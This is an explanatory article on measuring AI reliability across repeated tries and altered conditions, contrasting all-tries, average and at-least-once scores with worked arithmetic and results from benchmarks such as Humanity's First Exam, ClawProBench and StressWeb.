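With repeated runs, the worst-condition score means little, because nobody is stuck in "try 2". Suppose a model always solves half of its tasks and solves each of the others 50% of the time. Its average on any single try is 75%. The share of tasks that it solves on all three of three tries is

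0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5³ = 56.25%

By contrast, the lowest of the three runs' averages would be about 72% with 100 tasks and closer to 75% with more. It falls below 75% only because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be lower than their true average. The 56.25% figure does not depend on the number of tasks.

### More tries, lower score

If the model solves task i with probability p_i on each try, and the tries are independent, then

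all-tries score for k tries = average over tasks of p_i^k

Unless p is 0 or 1, p^k shrinks as k grows, so adding tries lowers the score even though the model has not changed. The next table compares the model from the example with one that solves every task 80% of the time.

| Number of tries | Half always, half 50% of the time | Every task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
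| 3 | 56.3 | 51.2 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 16.8 |

The models rank differently with two tries than with three. Scores from different numbers of tries also cannot be compared. If one developer reported 50.2% from eight tries and another reported 51.2% from three, the second model would look slightly more reliable, but the first is five points ahead when both get three tries.

A tester who ran n tries of a task can also calculate the score for a smaller number of tries, k. If the model succeeded in c of the n tries, the share of sets of k tries that contain only successes is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a task with five successes in six tries, this gives 5/15 = 33% for four tries. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 48%, and this method overestimates the score on average.

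### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) combines repeated runs and small variations in one score. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

To build Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind drew up a list of 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule, from AI models' mistakes that people had shared on social media. It then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without expert knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. This produced 321 seeds, and the finished exam has 136 families of four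 questions covering 20 of the skills. Each family consists of a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The models answered every question six times, without web search or code. The main score, family pass⁴, requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The similar-looking pass@4 requires only one correct answer in four tries.

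The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, and each reached 100% on the family version of pass@4. On family pass⁴ they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on all 16. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on all 16, and the lowest score of any model was 18.6%.

If each of Astra's answers had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get all 16 right in 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of families. It actually does so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. With 136 families, that score has a standard error of up to 2.3 points, so the exam cannot separate models with close scores.

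Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include a picture. The most common were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

The scores do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only seeds that a model had already failed. This selection may also make newer models look better than they are. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over six months, but a model that failed a seed by chance during selection would tend to do better on a second attempt even without improving.

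Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on these questions, and that at least three of the four got each seed right. The average is for one attempt at each seed, so it is comparable with the models' one-try scores, not with the 85.8%. The best models score higher than the raters on one try, although their figure also covers the variants.

Mistakes in marking matter more when a single failure counts against a whole family. If a marker wrongly rejected 0.5% of correct answers, a perfect model would score only 0.995¹⁶ = 92.3% when all 16 answers must be accepted. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of questions about pictures, reviewed 71 cases in which a model's failure rested on a single wrong answer. The reviewers upheld the failure in 57 cases (80%). In the other 14, the marker should have accepted the answer, the question was faulty, or the evidence was in dispute. Kelly and colleagues limited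 this risk by choosing tasks with text answers that can be marked objectively.

### Agents that solve a task once

Software agents have more chances to go wrong, because each task takes many steps. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) tested agents on 68 tasks that resemble office work. The agent receives files, works through them with tools and returns its answer in a fixed format. Each of the 37 entries, a model together with the software that runs it, attempted every task three times. On average, an entry solved 66.4% of the tasks at least once and 28.9% all three times.

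If both averages weight the tasks in the same way, 33.6% of tasks were never solved in three tries, 28.9% were always solved and 37.5% were sometimes solved. The success rate on a single try is then between 41.4%, if each "sometimes" task was solved once, and 53.9%, if each was solved twice. Two of the three possible pairs of tries at a "sometimes" task have different outcomes, so the results of two tries by the same agent at the same task differed about 25% of the time (two-thirds of 37.5%).

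Xiao chose the tasks partly because six models disagreed on them, and removed tasks that were too easy or that all the models failed in the same way. A random sample of office requests would probably have fewer "sometimes" tasks and a smaller gap.

Agents with similar average scores can differ greatly in consistency. On a larger set of 102 tasks, GPT-5.5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro averaged 0.693 and 0.685 on a scale that gives partial credit for each task. GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three tries 62.7% of the time, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro did so 46.5% of the time.

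In the ranking for this larger set, Xiao takes the cube root of the all-three rate to put it on the scale of a single try. The conversion is exact only if a model solves every task with the same probability p, since the all-three rate is then p³. The model that always solves half of its tasks succeeds on 75% of single tries, but the cube root of its all-three rate of 56.25% is 82.5%, and the eighth root of its score on eight tries is 91.7%. Taking roots therefore does not make scores from different numbers of tries comparable.

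Xiao also ran four models in three harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to its files and tools. The table shows how many of the 68 tasks each model solved on all three tries.

| Model | OpenClaw | IronClaw | NanoClaw | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28.0 | 28 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 27 | 30 | 18 | 25.0 | 18 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 22 | 20 | 23 | 21.7 | 20 |
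| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 11 | 24 | 18.0 | 11 |

Here each harness is a condition, and the score within it is an all-tries score. Qwen scores higher than GLM on average, but its lowest score is two tasks below GLM's, a difference that could easily be chance. No harness is the worst for every model. DeepSeek's scores vary by 13 tasks, or 19.1 percentage points, across harnesses. Chance alone would produce an average range of at most about six tasks, so the harness probably matters for that model.

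### Changed websites

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, studied changes to the websites themselves. They built 10 websites with 149 tasks, such as filling in forms or searching for an item, and gave agents each task in a clean version and six altered ones. Two versions change the appearance of the page or clutter its code. In a third, clicks and typing fail 35% of the time, and in a fourth, pop-up windows interrupt the task. The last two require a double click where a single click would normally work, with or without a written notice on the page.

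A program checks whether the agent has reached certain points in each task. The scores below are the percentages of these checkpoints passed, so partial progress counts.

| Model | Clean | Double click, with notice | Double click, no notice | Average of all seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 38.3 | 33.7 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 39.4 | 28.9 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 25.4 | 43.6 |
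| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 29.0 | 23.4 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 28.9 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7 | 26.5 | 24.8 | 40.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 35.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 34.6 |

Every model scored lowest in the double-click condition without a written notice, where GPT-5.2 lost 32 of its 55.5 points. The notice raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 by about ten points but had almost no effect on GLM-4.6V's. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in all seven versions.

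On this test, o4-mini has the highest average score and the highest worst score of the eight models, so choosing the most robust model doesn't mean accepting a lower average. The ratio of worst to clean score is again misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest ratio, at 56%, but its clean score is the lowest of the eight and its worst score is only sixth.

Some of the drop may reflect the rules of the test. Agents had at most 100 steps, and in the worst condition the models used between 82 and 98 on average, so many runs must have ended at or near the limit. Bai and colleagues also chose how severe each alteration was, and the clean version counts for only one-seventh of the average. An agent that rarely encounters double-click pages would do better in use than its average score. The models all date from 2025, so the scores don't show how current agents would do.

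These worst-condition scores are also upper limits on the share of checkpoints an agent would pass in all versions. For GPT-5.2, that share can't exceed 23.4%, and it would be lower if the agent failed different checkpoints in different versions.

### When every try has to succeed

The all-tries score suits tasks that a system will repeat without supervision. An agent that gets a monthly payroll right 98% of the time has a 78% chance (0.98¹²) of a year without an error. It also suits actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment, because a second attempt does not reverse the first.

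Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a small error rate at each step can make an agent fail most multi-step tasks. If the steps are independent and any error ruins the job, the chance of success is the product of the steps' one-try success rates, not the all-tries score on any one step. With 97% success per step, a 23-step job is therefore more likely to fail than to succeed.

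The average is enough when many people each ask a question once and every wrong answer does the same amount of harm. A chatbot that is right 75% of the time gives 250,000 wrong answers to a million such people, whether it fails on the same quarter of the questions or a random quarter each time. The all-tries score helps in deciding which questions the chatbot should not answer, which is possible only if its failures are concentrated on certain questions.

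The all-tries standard is too strict when failures are easy to spot and the task is easy to retry. A programmer can run tests on an agent's code and ask again if they fail. An agent that succeeds on 50% of tries will solve 87.5% of tasks within three tries, but its all-tries score is 12.5%. The at-least-once score is the better guide for this programmer, as long as the tests catch the errors.

Suppose instead that the tests accept every correct program but also 10% of the wrong ones. Each try ends with a correct program accepted (50%), a wrong program accepted (5%) or a rejection (45%). After up to three tries, the programmer has a correct program for 83% of tasks, a wrong program that passed the tests for another 8%, and no program for the remaining 9%. More tries would leave fewer tasks without a program, but would also let more wrong programs pass.

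Retries also don't help with tasks that a model never solves. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, all eight models got the same 461 of 2,876 questions (16%) wrong on all three runs. Counting was among the hardest skills, with accuracy between 4.6% and 27.5%. On those 461 questions, the all-tries and at-least-once scores are both zero, and only a better model would raise them.
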